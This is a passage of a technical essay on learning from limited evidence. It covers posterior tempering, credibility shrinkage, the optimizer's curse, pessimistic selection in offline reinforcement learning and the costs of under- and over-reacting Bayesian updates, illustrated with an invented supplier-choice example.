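Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, compared five ways of choosing the exponent on simulated regressions with 100 to 5,000 observations. With SafeBayes and cross-validation by squared error, the exponent settled at a constant. With cross-validation by predictive probability, it shrank towards zero when the model was wrong and was infinite about half the time when the model was right. The researchers also applied SafeBayes, which cannot give an exponent above one, to wage data for 28,155 American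 men. The exponents were overwhelmingly close to one, even after the researchers removed relevant variables from the model, so these data gave little reason to temper.

Other evidence is more favourable. Zafar and Nicholls (2024), in *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*, applied tempering to a model of how the meanings of words change over time. For the word "bank", an exponent of 0.5 gave more accurate probabilities than an exponent of 1 in all five test sets. The smallest improvement in Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities) was from 0.106 to 0.103, and the largest was from 0.189 to 0.173.

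Zafar and Nicholls choose the smallest exponent at which the real data still look plausible beside data simulated from the fitted model. This rule gives 0.4 in all five sets, which also beats an exponent of 1 in each. However, Le (2026) proves in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* that the rule fails for ordinary linear regression with a standard uninformative prior. The outcome of the check then depends only on the number of observations, the number of coefficients and the exponent, not on the data themselves, and the rule typically picks the smallest exponent on the list. In Le's simulations, the resulting 90% prediction intervals contained 97–99% of outcomes and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from an exponent chosen on held-out data.

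Le recommends held-out data for such cases, and Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025) develop that approach in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*. They put a prior on the exponent η and update it according to how well each value predicts the held-out data. The prior makes it harder for a few held-out observations to push the exponent to an extreme. In their experiments, the method outperformed ordinary Bayesian inference on simulated test data and chose near-optimal values in a large text problem. In their simplest example, with normally distributed data, noise variance σ² and a prior variance of 1, the weight on the data is n/(n + σ²/η), which is the credibility formula with k = σ²/η.

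### A worked calibration

Suppose the buyer has tried ten comparable suppliers in the past, with twenty deliveries from each. The figures are invented.

| Supplier | Punctual in first 3 | Punctual in next 17 | Total out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 13 | 16 |
| D | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| E | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| F | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| G | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| H | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| I | 1 | 11 | 12 |
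| J | 1 | 7 | 8 |

To estimate k, the buyer works from the totals. The average share of punctual deliveries is 0.5.

1. The variance of the ten shares, dividing by nine, is 0.0339. This contains both real differences and luck.
2. For each supplier, the noise in a single delivery is share × (1 − share) × 20/19, where the last factor corrects for the limited sample. The average over the ten suppliers is 0.231.
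3. Luck therefore accounts for 0.231/20, or 0.0116, of the variance in the shares. The remaining 0.0223 is the variance between suppliers.
4. The ratio 0.231/0.0223 gives k = 10.3.

If the result of step 3 had been zero or less, the buyer would have had no evidence that suppliers differ and should have given a new supplier's record no weight.

After three punctual deliveries out of three, the estimate for a new supplier is 0.5 + 0.5 × 3/13.3, or 0.61, so the known supplier, at 0.65, is still the better choice. The estimate would be 0.64 after four out of four and 0.66 after five out of five, so the buyer should switch after five, as in the benchmark.

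The buyer can also test the amount of damping directly by using the first three deliveries to predict what share of the next seventeen arrive on time. The estimates in the table start from the uniform prior and temper the update, which in this case is the same as changing k.

| Exponent η | Equivalent k | Estimate after 3 in 3 | Mean squared error on later deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.0425 |
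| 0.5 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.0304 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.615 | 0.0248 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.57 | 0.0255 |
| 0 | No updating | 0.50 | 0.0299 |

The undamped learner predicts worse than one that ignores the first three deliveries. With an exponent of 0.5 it does only as well as ignoring them, and the best value on the list is 0.2. The errors at 0.2 and 0.1 are almost the same, so the buyer doesn't need to set the exponent precisely. The three suppliers that began with a perfect streak were on time for 53% of their later deliveries. Three suppliers are too few to distinguish 0.53 from 0.615, but 0.53 is far below 0.8.

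Ten suppliers give only a rough estimate of k. Leaving out one supplier at a time produces values from 8.6 to 17. Dean notes that the formula is no longer strictly optimal once k is itself an estimate. The buyer's decision stays the same here, because whichever supplier is left out, the estimate after three successes in three stays between 0.54 and 0.64, below the known supplier's 0.65.

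## Correcting for having picked the option with the best run

The methods so far assess each option by itself, but a buyer may try ten suppliers and keep the one with the best run. In the running example, where success rates follow the Beta(5,5) distribution, a new option has a 16% chance of succeeding three times out of three. The chance that at least one of ten new options does so is 82%. The best of ten will therefore probably have a perfect start, even if none is exceptional.

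### The optimizer's curse

The problem affects even a learner that never over-reacts to any single option. Suppose ten options are all worth zero. The learner's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. It picks the option with the highest estimate.

The highest estimate is below x only if all ten are, which has probability F(x)¹⁰, where F(x) is the probability that one estimate is below x. A single estimate is below 1.5 with probability 0.933, and 0.933¹⁰ is 0.50, so the winner's estimate exceeds 1.5 half the time. Its average is

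∫ x · 10 F(x)⁹ f(x) dx = 1.54

where f is the density of one estimate. The winner is worth zero like the rest, so the learner overestimates it by 1.54 on average.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. The table gives the average disappointment (the chosen option's estimated value minus its true value) in standard deviations of the estimates. The figures for up to ten options are Smith and Winkler's, as reproduced by Ben-Haim (2019) in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The last figure is from *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

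| Number of equally good options | Average disappointment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | About 2 |

If the estimates are unbiased, the average disappointment, meaning the winner's estimate minus its true value, is at least zero whatever the options are worth. The winner's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher than the best option's. The disappointment is therefore at least as large as the best option's estimate minus that option's true value, which averages zero.

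The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ, because the learner then picks the best one more often. Smith and Winkler simulated three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ. Their original article understated the disappointment because of a simulation error, which they corrected in *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (2007).

| Gap Δ between neighbouring options | Chance of picking the best | Disappointment, original | Disappointment, corrected |
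|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Even a learner that picks correctly three times in four should therefore expect a noticeable disappointment.

Picking the option with the highest estimate leads to less overrating when the estimates share the same errors. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the learner picks it. If the errors always match, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time and is correct on average. A buyer who tried every supplier in the same quiet week would overrate them all by about the same amount, so the best supplier's lead would not look larger.

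### What shrinkage does to the winner's estimate

Smith and Winkler propose replacing each estimate with its Bayesian average given the data. If the prior and the likelihood are right, this removes the curse completely. The Bayesian average already uses everything in the data, and the data alone determine which option wins, so knowing that an option won adds no information. The buyer who follows the benchmark expects 0.615 from a supplier that delivered on time three times out of three, and on average gets 0.615, whether that supplier was the only one tried or the best of ten. A buyer with the uniform prior expects 0.8 from the same supplier but also gets 0.615 on average.

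Suppose the true values of ten options vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, equal to that of the noise. The correct weight on each raw estimate is then one half. The table shows what happens if the learner uses a prior with a different spread.

| Assumed spread of true values | Weight on the raw estimate | Winner's estimate | Winner's true value | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
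| Unlimited (no shrinkage) | 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.74 | 1.09 | 0.65 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.5 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 1.09 | −0.65 |

The winner's true value is the same in every row because all four learners pick the same option. When every option has equally noisy data, shrinkage changes the estimates but not their order. A wrong spread can lead to a worse choice when the learner compares the winner with something else. For example, a winner with an estimate of 1.74 looks better than a known option worth 1.5, but is worth only 1.09 on average. A wrong average also causes errors. If the learner thinks that options average 1 when they average 0, a weight of one half makes every estimate 0.5 too high.

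Ben-Haim objects that the learner may have no good source for these probabilities. The learner could estimate the prior from the options themselves, as in the worked calibration with ten suppliers, using what statisticians call a hierarchical model. According to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), both Smith and Winkler's article and an overlapping paper on decision trees published a year later used hierarchical Bayesian analysis.

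### When a perfect record is worse evidence than a good one

Shrinking records of equal length toward the average never changes their order, so it relies on better records indicating better options on average. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed in 2012 that this relationship can fail at the extremes. In one of their models, simulated players went through 50 rounds, and each success made the next more likely. The players differed in skill and in how strongly one result affected the next. Those with results just below the top were often more skilled than those with the very best results.

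A smaller example shows why. Suppose half of all suppliers are good, with an 80% chance of success, and half are ordinary, with a 50% chance. In half of each group, each supplier's ten results are independent. In the other half, the first result determines the other nine, perhaps because an early success gets the supplier better staff and easier orders.

| Successes in ten trials | Probability that the supplier is good |
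|---|---|
| 8 | 87% |
| 9 | 96% |
| 10 | 64% |

A supplier with nine successes in ten must have independent results, and an ordinary supplier with independent results rarely does that well. But an ordinary supplier whose first result decides the rest has a 50% chance of a perfect record. Even if the first result decides the rest for only one supplier in ten, the probability that a supplier is better than ordinary is 78% after ten successes, compared with 96% after nine.

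Denrell and Liu's other model adds random noise to performance instead, with similar results. As the blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains, moderately skilled players far outnumber highly skilled ones, so the lucky ones among them can fill most of the top places. The kind of noise matters, because when skill and errors are both normally distributed and the errors are equally noisy for everyone, a higher result always indicates higher expected skill. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, in *When More Selection is Worse*, describe a related paradox in which repeated selection first raises and then lowers the average skill of survivors. This happens when luck persists from one period to the next and has a long tail, so that an extreme result is more likely to reflect extreme luck than great skill.

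The pattern also appears in data on pop music. *A normative theory of luck* (2023) reports Liu's analysis of 8,297 acts on the American Billboard 100 chart from 1980 to 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to reach only about 40th to 45th place on average. Acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best predicted rank for their next single. The next single's rank measures success rather than talent, but success is what a record label wants to predict when deciding whom to sign.

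Evidence from Sweden is weaker. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol compared men's scores on a military cognitive test with their earnings around age forty. Average scores rose with earnings over most of the range, levelled off above roughly 600,000 kronor a year (about €60,000) and dipped slightly at the very top. A plateau fits the luck models, but it would also appear if top jobs depended on family connections or on abilities the test did not measure.

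Nine successes out of ten cannot rank above ten out of ten, whatever the values of k and the exponent. A buyer who suspects that early successes cause later ones has to include that effect in the likelihood, or use results that the early successes could not have affected.

### Ranking options by a lower bound

When options have records of different lengths, pessimism is an alternative to shrinkage. It means ranking options by a low but plausible value instead of by the estimate itself. For success rates, a common choice is the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval. This is the rate p at which the observed share of successes would be 1.96 standard deviations above what one would expect. For an unbroken run of n successes, p solves

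1 − p = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

which gives p = n/(n + 3.84). Three successes in three therefore score 3/6.84, or 0.44. The formula for mixed records is longer and gives 0.60 for 70 successes in 100.

| Record | Raw share | Shrinkage with k = 10 | Wilson lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 in 100 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 55 in 100 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 3 in 3 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| 40 in 100 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
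| 2 in 3 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| No trials | None | 0.50 | 0 |

Both methods rank 70 in 100 above three in three, and under either one a new option would need six successes in a row to overtake the 70 in 100. They disagree about options that look mediocre or bad but have long records, because shrinkage moves a short record towards the average option and the Wilson bound moves it towards the worst. The Wilson bound ranks 55 in 100 narrowly above three in three, and 40 in 100 above two in three, although an option with two successes in three trials is probably better than one that has failed 60 times in 100.

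The Wilson bound needs no prior, but it ignores what the learner knows about comparable options. If the alternative is the known option at 0.65, a learner using the bound switches after eight successes in a row, while the benchmark switches after five. The bound is also a poor forecast, because it gives 0.44 to an option that has succeeded in all three of its trials, below the average of 0.5 for untried options.

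The 95% level is a convention, and a learner could choose a stricter or looser one. Ben-Haim suggests starting instead from the outcome the learner needs. For each option, he subtracts the required outcome from the estimate and divides the difference by the scale of the estimate's possible error. He picks the option with the largest ratio, because its estimate can be furthest off, relative to its error scale, before the result falls short. Suppose one supplier is expected to save a buyer £10,000, with an error scale of £4,000, and another is expected to save £8,000, with an error scale of £1,000. A buyer who needs to save £6,000 would choose the second supplier, which has a ratio of 2 compared with 1 for the first. A buyer who needs to save £7,500 would choose the first, which has a ratio of 0.63 compared with 0.5 for the second.

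### Guarantees for learning from a fixed data set

Much of the theory of pessimism comes from research on offline reinforcement learning, where a program must learn how to act from existing records and cannot run new trials. Its main result has a short proof when the learner makes a single choice. Suppose each option's estimated value has a margin of error, and every true value lies within its margin. The pessimist picks the option with the highest estimate minus margin. The true value of that option is at least its estimate minus its margin, which is at least the best option's estimate minus its margin. The best option's estimate is itself at least its true value minus its margin, so the pessimist loses at most twice the best option's margin, however uncertain the other estimates are.

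Similar arguments give limits for a neutral learner, which ranks options by estimate alone, and for an optimist, which ranks them by estimate plus margin. The table uses an illustrative margin of 1/√n for an option with n trials.

| Rule | Most it can lose | Best option tried 100 times, rivals 3 times | Best option tried 3 times, rivals 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Twice the best option's margin | 0.20 | 1.15 |
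| Neutral | The best option's margin plus the winner's | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Optimistic | Twice the winner's margin | 1.15 | 0.20 |

Since success rates lie between 0 and 1, a limit of 1.15 is no protection at all.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the pessimistic guarantee to sequences of decisions in which each action affects the next situation. They trace the learner's loss to three sources: too little data about the best course of action, imperfect optimisation, and "spurious correlation", which arises when a course of action with few records happens to have gone well. Their algorithm removes the loss from spurious correlation by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty at every step. (Learners that can keep collecting data often add a bonus for uncertainty instead.) The remaining loss depends on how well the data cover the best course of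 action, and for one standard class of problems no method can do much better by that measure.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) shows that when the data come mostly from an expert, the loss under pessimism shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the number of records N grows, faster than the usual 1/√N.

These results do not show that pessimism is always best. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) prove that pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules have the same worst-case loss, up to a logarithmic factor. Each rule adds α/√n to an option's average result, where n is the number of times that option has been tried, and picks the option with the highest total. α is negative for a pessimistic rule, zero for a neutral one and positive for an optimistic one, and the result holds provided α is not too large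 in either direction. The loss is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of trials of the least-tried option, and no rule can improve on that rate. If one option has 100 trials and another has three, a pessimistic rule may miss the less-tried option when it is very good, while an optimistic rule may pick it when it is very bad, and both mistakes count equally in the worst-case comparison.

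No rule comes close to the best possible result in every problem, either. Xiao and colleagues prove that a rule that does as well as possible in one problem must do far worse than the best rule in another.

They give two arguments for pessimism. The first compares guarantees when some options, chosen at random, have plentiful data and the rest have one trial each. Optimism can have the better guarantee only if the well-tested options are exactly the worst ones. That happens half the time with two options, one of them well tested, and once in 252 cases with ten options, five of them well tested. A better guarantee does not ensure a smaller actual loss, but in their simulations with 100 options, pessimism also did better when the data came mostly from a good option, while optimism did better when the good options had few trials. Many business records resemble the first of these simulated cases,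 because firms tend to keep using what works.

The second argument uses a different criterion, proposed by Xiao and colleagues, which judges the loss in each problem against how hard it is to estimate the best option's value from the data. Pessimism is optimal by that standard, since its loss is at most twice the best option's margin. Missing a good supplier with three deliveries is excusable under this criterion, but choosing a bad supplier with three deliveries over a good one with a hundred is not. The criterion suits a buyer who would have to defend the choice from the records. It is no use to a buyer who knows the right prior and cares only about average payoff, because the best choice is then, by definition, the option with the highest Bayesian estimate.

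### Checking the promised gain

Researchers were still finding the optimizer's curse in published work in 2026. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 *Management Science* papers that fitted a model to data, used it to choose a policy and reported how much the policy would improve results. All but two calculated the improvement from a model's predictions, and 35 used the same model that had chosen the policy.

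To see how large the error could be, Bastani and colleagues simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They built the data so that no assignment could do better than a random one. A standard method still gave an estimated employment gain of around 60%, within the 22–75% range found in published studies of such programmes. The published gains may still be partly or wholly real. One of the teams that published them has begun to calculate gains without a model, and Bastani and colleagues describe the preliminary results as promising.

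Their analysis also shows a limit of shrinkage. Flexible prediction models usually include a form of it, called regularisation, to avoid fitting noise. Regularisation can cause errors that are small for assignments that are common in the historical data but large for rare ones, and a policy chosen for its high predictions may use those rare assignments often. Fitting one model to half the data to choose the policy and a second model to the other half to judge it doesn't solve the problem, because both models can have the same errors.

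A safer method uses the actual outcomes of past assignments. If refugees were assigned to ten cities at random, about one in ten went to the city the new policy would have chosen. Their employment rate gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's effect, as long as the analyst did not also use their records to choose the policy. The estimate is noisy when there are many possible assignments, so some researchers now look for policies whose advantage is likely to be statistically significant in fresh data, even if the expected gain is somewhat smaller. Bastani and colleagues see a similar principle in pessimism, which also favours choices the data can support.

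The buyer with ten suppliers can run an equivalent check by placing a few more orders with the winner and judging it on those alone. In the example with ten worthless options, the winner's first estimate averages 1.54, but an estimate of it from new data averages zero.

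## When the learner's model is right: what damping costs and what it prevents

A buyer who keeps placing orders will eventually have enough deliveries to judge any supplier. Whether the size of each update matters less over time depends partly on whether the learner's model is right, meaning that it gives the true process a prior probability above zero. When the model is right, damping can only hurt a Bayesian learner, but it can prevent an over-reacting learner from making a permanent mistake.

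### Whether the learner reaches the truth

Epstein, Noor and Sandroni (2010), in *Non-Bayesian Learning*, study learners that move their beliefs γ times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes after every observation. A learner under-reacts if γ is below one, which is linear damping, and over-reacts if γ is above one. They prove that an under-reacting learner's forecasts become accurate with probability one, provided that γ stays above some positive minimum and the learner sets it before seeing each observation. An over-reacting learner may also reach the truth, but it may instead become certain of a false hypothesis.

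Their example is a fair coin that the learner thinks may be biased towards tails. Suppose the only alternative is a coin that lands heads 40% of the time, and the learner has become almost sure of it. Under Bayes' rule, a head multiplies the learner's small remaining belief in the fair coin by 0.5/0.4, or 1.25, and a tail multiplies it by 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. Heads and tails are equally common, so the belief tends to recover if the product of the two factors is above one and shrink if it is below.

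| γ | Factor after a head | Factor after a tail | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.125 | 0.917 | 1.03 |
| 1 (Bayes' rule) | 1.25 | 0.833 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.667 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.67 |

With a fair coin, the product at γ = 2 is exactly one whatever the learner believes, so a learner that moves up to twice as far as Bayes' rule prescribes still reaches the truth. One that moves four times as far can get stuck on a wrong belief. Epstein and colleagues conjecture that other problems have a similar threshold. They first put the chance of ending up wrong in such cases at one half or more, but in a corrigendum they establish only that it is above zero.

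The proof for under-reaction is short. Let q be the learner's belief in the true hypothesis, and let R be the probability that this hypothesis gave to the latest outcome, divided by the probability that the learner gave to it. Bayes' rule multiplies q by R, and the damped rule multiplies it by 1 − γ + γR. Because the logarithm curves downwards,

log(1 − γ + γR) ≥ γ log R

The average of log R under the true process is never negative, since no forecast beats the true probabilities on average. So log q tends to rise, but it cannot exceed zero, and a theorem about such processes implies that it must converge. It can converge only if R approaches one, which means the learner's forecasts come to match the true probabilities.

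The inequality reverses when γ is above one, so this argument doesn't apply to an over-reacting learner. But q itself still rises on average, whatever γ is. In the coin example, the learner always ends up certain of one hypothesis or the other, so if it starts at 50%, it must end up right at least half the time.

Under-reaction also loses its guarantee if γ depends on the outcome. Suppose the learner updates fully after tails but only halfway after heads. When it is almost sure of the biased coin, each head multiplies its belief in the fair coin by about 1.125 and each tail by about 0.833. The product is 0.94, so the learner eventually becomes convinced that the fair coin is biased. Any discount on heads of more than 20% has this effect here. A buyer worried about lucky streaks might well discount a new supplier's successes but not its failures, and could then permanently underrate a supplier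 that had done nothing wrong.

Some forms of over-reaction are harmless in the long run. Epstein and colleagues describe a learner that, after each observation, shifts part of its belief to whichever hypothesis exactly matches the success rate so far. They compare this bias to the hot-hand fallacy, but the learner's forecasts still become accurate because the observed success rate approaches the true one. If a learner with two hypotheses counts every trial five times, its log odds move five times as far as they should, but they still move towards the truth because multiplying by five doesn't change their direction.

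### How much longer the truth takes

Two learners that both reach the truth can differ greatly in how long they take. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2024), in *Welfare Comparisons for Biased Learning*, measure this with an efficiency index. To calculate it for two hypotheses, one finds the record that would leave the learner undecided and asks how unusual that record would be if one of the hypotheses were true. If s is the share of successes in that record and p is the true success rate, the answer is

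s × ln(s/p) + (1 − s) × ln((1 − s)/(1 − p))

This formula gives one value for each hypothesis, and the index is the smaller one. After many signals, the probability of a wrong choice shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−index × number of signals).

Suppose good suppliers are punctual 80% of the time and bad ones 20%. A punctual delivery multiplies the odds that a supplier is good by four and a late one divides them by four, so a Bayesian learner is undecided when the share of punctual deliveries, s, is 0.5. The formula then gives 0.223 for both p = 0.8 and p = 0.2. If the learner gives late deliveries only half their proper weight, one punctual delivery cancels two late ones, so s is one third. The index falls to 0.049, because a bad supplier will fairly often make a third of its deliveries on time by chance.

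The table applies the index to several learners. The weights are exponents on the likelihood ratio, as in tempering.

| Weight on successes | Weight on failures | Index | Signals needed, relative to Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.223 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.223 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.223 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.188 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.049 | 4.6 |

Only the ratio of the two weights matters. A learner who weights successes more than four times as heavily as failures never finds out that a bad supplier is bad, because such a supplier delivers one success for every four failures. Frick and colleagues prove that giving all evidence the same wrong weight is the only bias of this kind that keeps the full Bayesian index.

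The ranking of two biases can reverse as evidence accumulates. After one signal, a learner with weights of 1 on successes and 0.9 on failures does at least as well in every decision as a learner with weights of 0.5 on both, because it is closer to the Bayesian benchmark after either outcome. After enough signals, the second learner does better in every decision that depends on which hypothesis is true, because its errors on successes and failures cancel out, while the first learner's errors all favour the supplier. The number of signals needed depends on the decision. For a streak of three, the one-signal ranking is probably the better guide.

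An experiment by Mobius and others, which Frick and colleagues cite, estimated weights of 0.27 on good news and 0.17 on bad news. With the signals in the supplier example, those weights give an index of 0.092. Lowering the weight on good news to 0.17 would raise the index to its full value of 0.223, even though the participants already under-react to both kinds of news.

Payoffs can differ at some stages even when the index is equal. Suppose the buyer starts from even odds that a supplier is good, gains 1 by signing a contract with a good supplier and loses 10 by signing with a bad one. Signing is worthwhile only when the odds that the supplier is good are above 10 to 1. The next table compares the average payoffs of a Bayesian buyer and a buyer who tempers with an exponent of 0.5.

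| Deliveries before the decision | Bayesian buyer | Tempered buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.216 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.452 | 0.435 |
| 20 | 0.496 | 0.495 |

After three successes in three deliveries, the Bayesian buyer's odds are 64 to 1, but the tempered buyer's are only 8 to 1, which is too low to sign, so the tempered buyer loses the whole gain. By twenty deliveries the loss is negligible. A learner whose model is already right therefore loses the most from damping when the record is short, which is when people are most likely to recommend it.

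Linear damping slows learning in a different way, which Frick and colleagues' index does not cover. In the coin example, a Bayesian learner typically needs about 110 tosses to reduce its belief in the biased coin from 10% to 1%, while a learner with γ = 0.5 needs about 430. The delay hardly affects forecasts, because a learner that still gives the biased coin a 10% probability expects heads 49% of the time. Massari (2025) proves in *Under-reaction* that, in a standard market model, a Bayesian trader never takes all the wealth of an equally patient, linearly damped trader with the same information. When the model is right, both survive because both learn the truth at comparable rates.

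Frick and colleagues show that when learners also have to work out how reliable the signals are, some biased learners identify the better option faster in the long run than those who use Bayes' rule. But Frick and colleagues evaluate each learner under a single level of reliability. Averaged over all the levels that a correct prior allows, no rule can beat Bayes' rule.

### The cost of misreading one signal

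Suppose a signal should raise a belief from 0.5 to 0.6. A learner that doubles the change in log odds reaches 0.69, and one that halves it reaches 0.55. A forecast's expected squared error exceeds the Bayesian forecast's by the square of the distance between them, which is about 0.0085 for the first learner and 0.0025 for the second. Ignoring the signal would add 0.01, so the over-reacting learner benefits little from it. If that learner tripled the change, it would reach 0.77, and its excess error would be nearly three times that of a learner that ignored the signal.

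This asymmetry depends on the strength of the signal.

| Correct belief | Doubled | Halved | Excess error, doubled | Excess error, halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.0085 | 0.0025 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.021 | 0.009 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.008 | 0.023 |

When the correct belief is above about 0.81, halving the update adds more squared error than doubling it, because a belief already close to one has little room to overshoot. Squared error also penalizes false certainty only mildly. If the penalty is instead minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome, doubling is still worse at 0.9, where it adds 0.13 to the expected penalty and halving adds 0.07.

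### Bets against an over-reacting learner

Squared errors have an upper limit, but losses from decisions may not. Suppose the learner should give an event a probability of 0.6 after good news but gives it 0.8. Someone offers a bet that pays £1 if the event happens and costs £3 if it doesn't. The learner expects to gain 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3, or £0.20, and accepts. On average it loses £0.60, because 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. With stakes ten thousand times as high, the average loss would be £6,000.

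*Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* credits Konstantin von Beringe and Mark Whitmeyer (2024) with the general result that an opponent can always exploit an agent that over-reacts, but never one that under-reacts. An under-reacting agent still sometimes accepts bad bets. Suppose good and bad news are equally likely and should move the learner's probability for an event to 0.6 and 0.4 respectively, but the learner moves only to 0.55 and 0.45. It is offered a bet that wins £1.30 if the event doesn't happen and loses £1 if it does. After good news, the learner expects to gain 3.5p and accepts, although the bet actually loses 8p on average. But it also accepts after bad news, when the bet gains 38p on average, so across both cases it gains an average of 15p.

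The same reasoning works for any single bet. A bet's expected value changes linearly with the belief, and an under-reacting learner's belief lies between the prior and the correct belief. If the bet is not good at the prior, the learner therefore accepts it only when it really is good. If the bet is good at the prior, the learner may accept it when it is bad at the correct belief, but declines it only when it really is bad. In that case the learner does at least as well as by always accepting, which would be profitable on average.

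This protection applies only when comparing news with no information. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* gives an example in which more detailed news hurts an under-reacting agent. An investment gains 20 if a hypothesis is true and loses 30 if it is false, so it is worth making only if the hypothesis has a probability above 0.6. The agent starts at 0.5 and always moves halfway to the correct belief. News that should lead to a belief of 0 or 0.75 takes it to 0.25 or 0.625, so it invests when it should and earns 5 on average. More detailed news splits the 0.75 into 0.625 and 0.875, equally often. When the correct belief is 0.625, the agent reaches only 0.5625 and wrongly declines, which lowers its average payoff to about 4.6.

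The exploitation result rests on several assumptions:

- The opponent knows how the learner misreads the news and can choose the terms of the bet.
- The stakes have no limit, and the learner can pay its losses.
- The learner accepts any bet that looks favourable, without wondering why someone is offering it.
- An under-reacting learner is safe only if its prior is right and its belief never overshoots the benchmark, even by a random slip.

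Few ordinary purchases meet all of these conditions. The buyer with the uniform prior who switches suppliers after three punctual deliveries loses an average of only 0.035 successful deliveries per order (0.65 − 0.615). Financial markets come closer because traders can choose both the terms and the size of a contract, but lenders and the learner's own wealth still limit the stakes.

When there is an opponent, partial damping reduces the loss on each bet but doesn't eliminate it. Even with halving, that buyer's estimate is 0.65, still above the benchmark. An opponent could offer a bet in which the buyer wins £37 on a success and loses £63 on a failure, and the buyer would accept and lose about £1.50 on average. Without damping, the opponent could change those amounts to £21 and £79 and win about £17 on average.

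An over-reacting trader's losses may also benefit other people. In the market model of *The social value of overreaction to information* (2024), such traders act more aggressively on their private information, so prices reveal more of it. A little over-reaction can raise or lower overall welfare, depending on how traders affect one another when they update by Bayes' rule.

### Over-reaction to surprises

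*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* finds another asymmetry. A learner can justify some patterns of reaction, but not others, by doubting its source. The paper's learner applies Bayes' rule to a mixture of what the source claims about its own accuracy and a fixed alternative theory. A surprise is a signal improbable under every hypothesis. The learner over-reacts to surprises if its belief moves further from the prior when a signal becomes rarer but keeps the same likelihood ratios.

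Suppose a referee claims to praise 60% of good suppliers and 40% of ordinary ones. If a buyer starts at even odds and trusts this claim, praise should raise the buyer's belief that a supplier is good to 0.6. But the buyer thinks the true figures are equally likely to be 40% and 20%, so the buyer averages the two pairs to get 50% and 30%, and reaches 0.625. If the referee instead claims to praise only 6% of good suppliers and 4% of ordinary ones, the averages are 23% and 12%, and the buyer reaches 0.66. The buyer's belief moves further when the claimed rates of praise are lower, even though the claimed likelihood ratio is the same.

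The same buyer behaves differently with a more informative referee, who claims to praise 60% of good suppliers and 20% of ordinary ones. Praise should now raise the buyer's belief that the supplier is good to 0.75, but it raises it only to 0.71, or to 0.68 if the praise is ten times rarer.

The paper proves that a learner under-reacts to surprises from every source exactly when the alternative theory is that signals carry no information. General doubt can therefore justify caution towards all surprising news. No fixed theory can make the learner over-react to surprises from every source, because the theory would have to be an exaggerated copy of every possible set of claims a source could make.

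The result covers which beliefs a learner can justify, but not the payoffs from holding them. The proof assumes at least four possible states of the world. With only two states, a learner whose alternative is a perfectly reliable source over-reacts to every imperfect source.

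## When the learner's model is wrong

Suppose a buyer recognises only two kinds of supplier: good ones, which deliver on time 80% of the time, and ordinary ones, which do so 50% of the time. If a supplier's true rate is 70%, the buyer's model is misspecified, meaning that none of its hypotheses is the process that generates the data. Epstein and colleagues' proof that under-reacting learners reach the truth doesn't apply here. But damping can improve forecasts permanently in this case, which it cannot do when the model is right.

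### Where Bayes' rule ends up

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that as data accumulate, a Bayesian's belief concentrates on whichever hypotheses are closest to the true process. If one hypothesis is closer than all the others, the learner becomes certain of it, although it is false. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of

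log (true probability of the outcome / its probability under the hypothesis)

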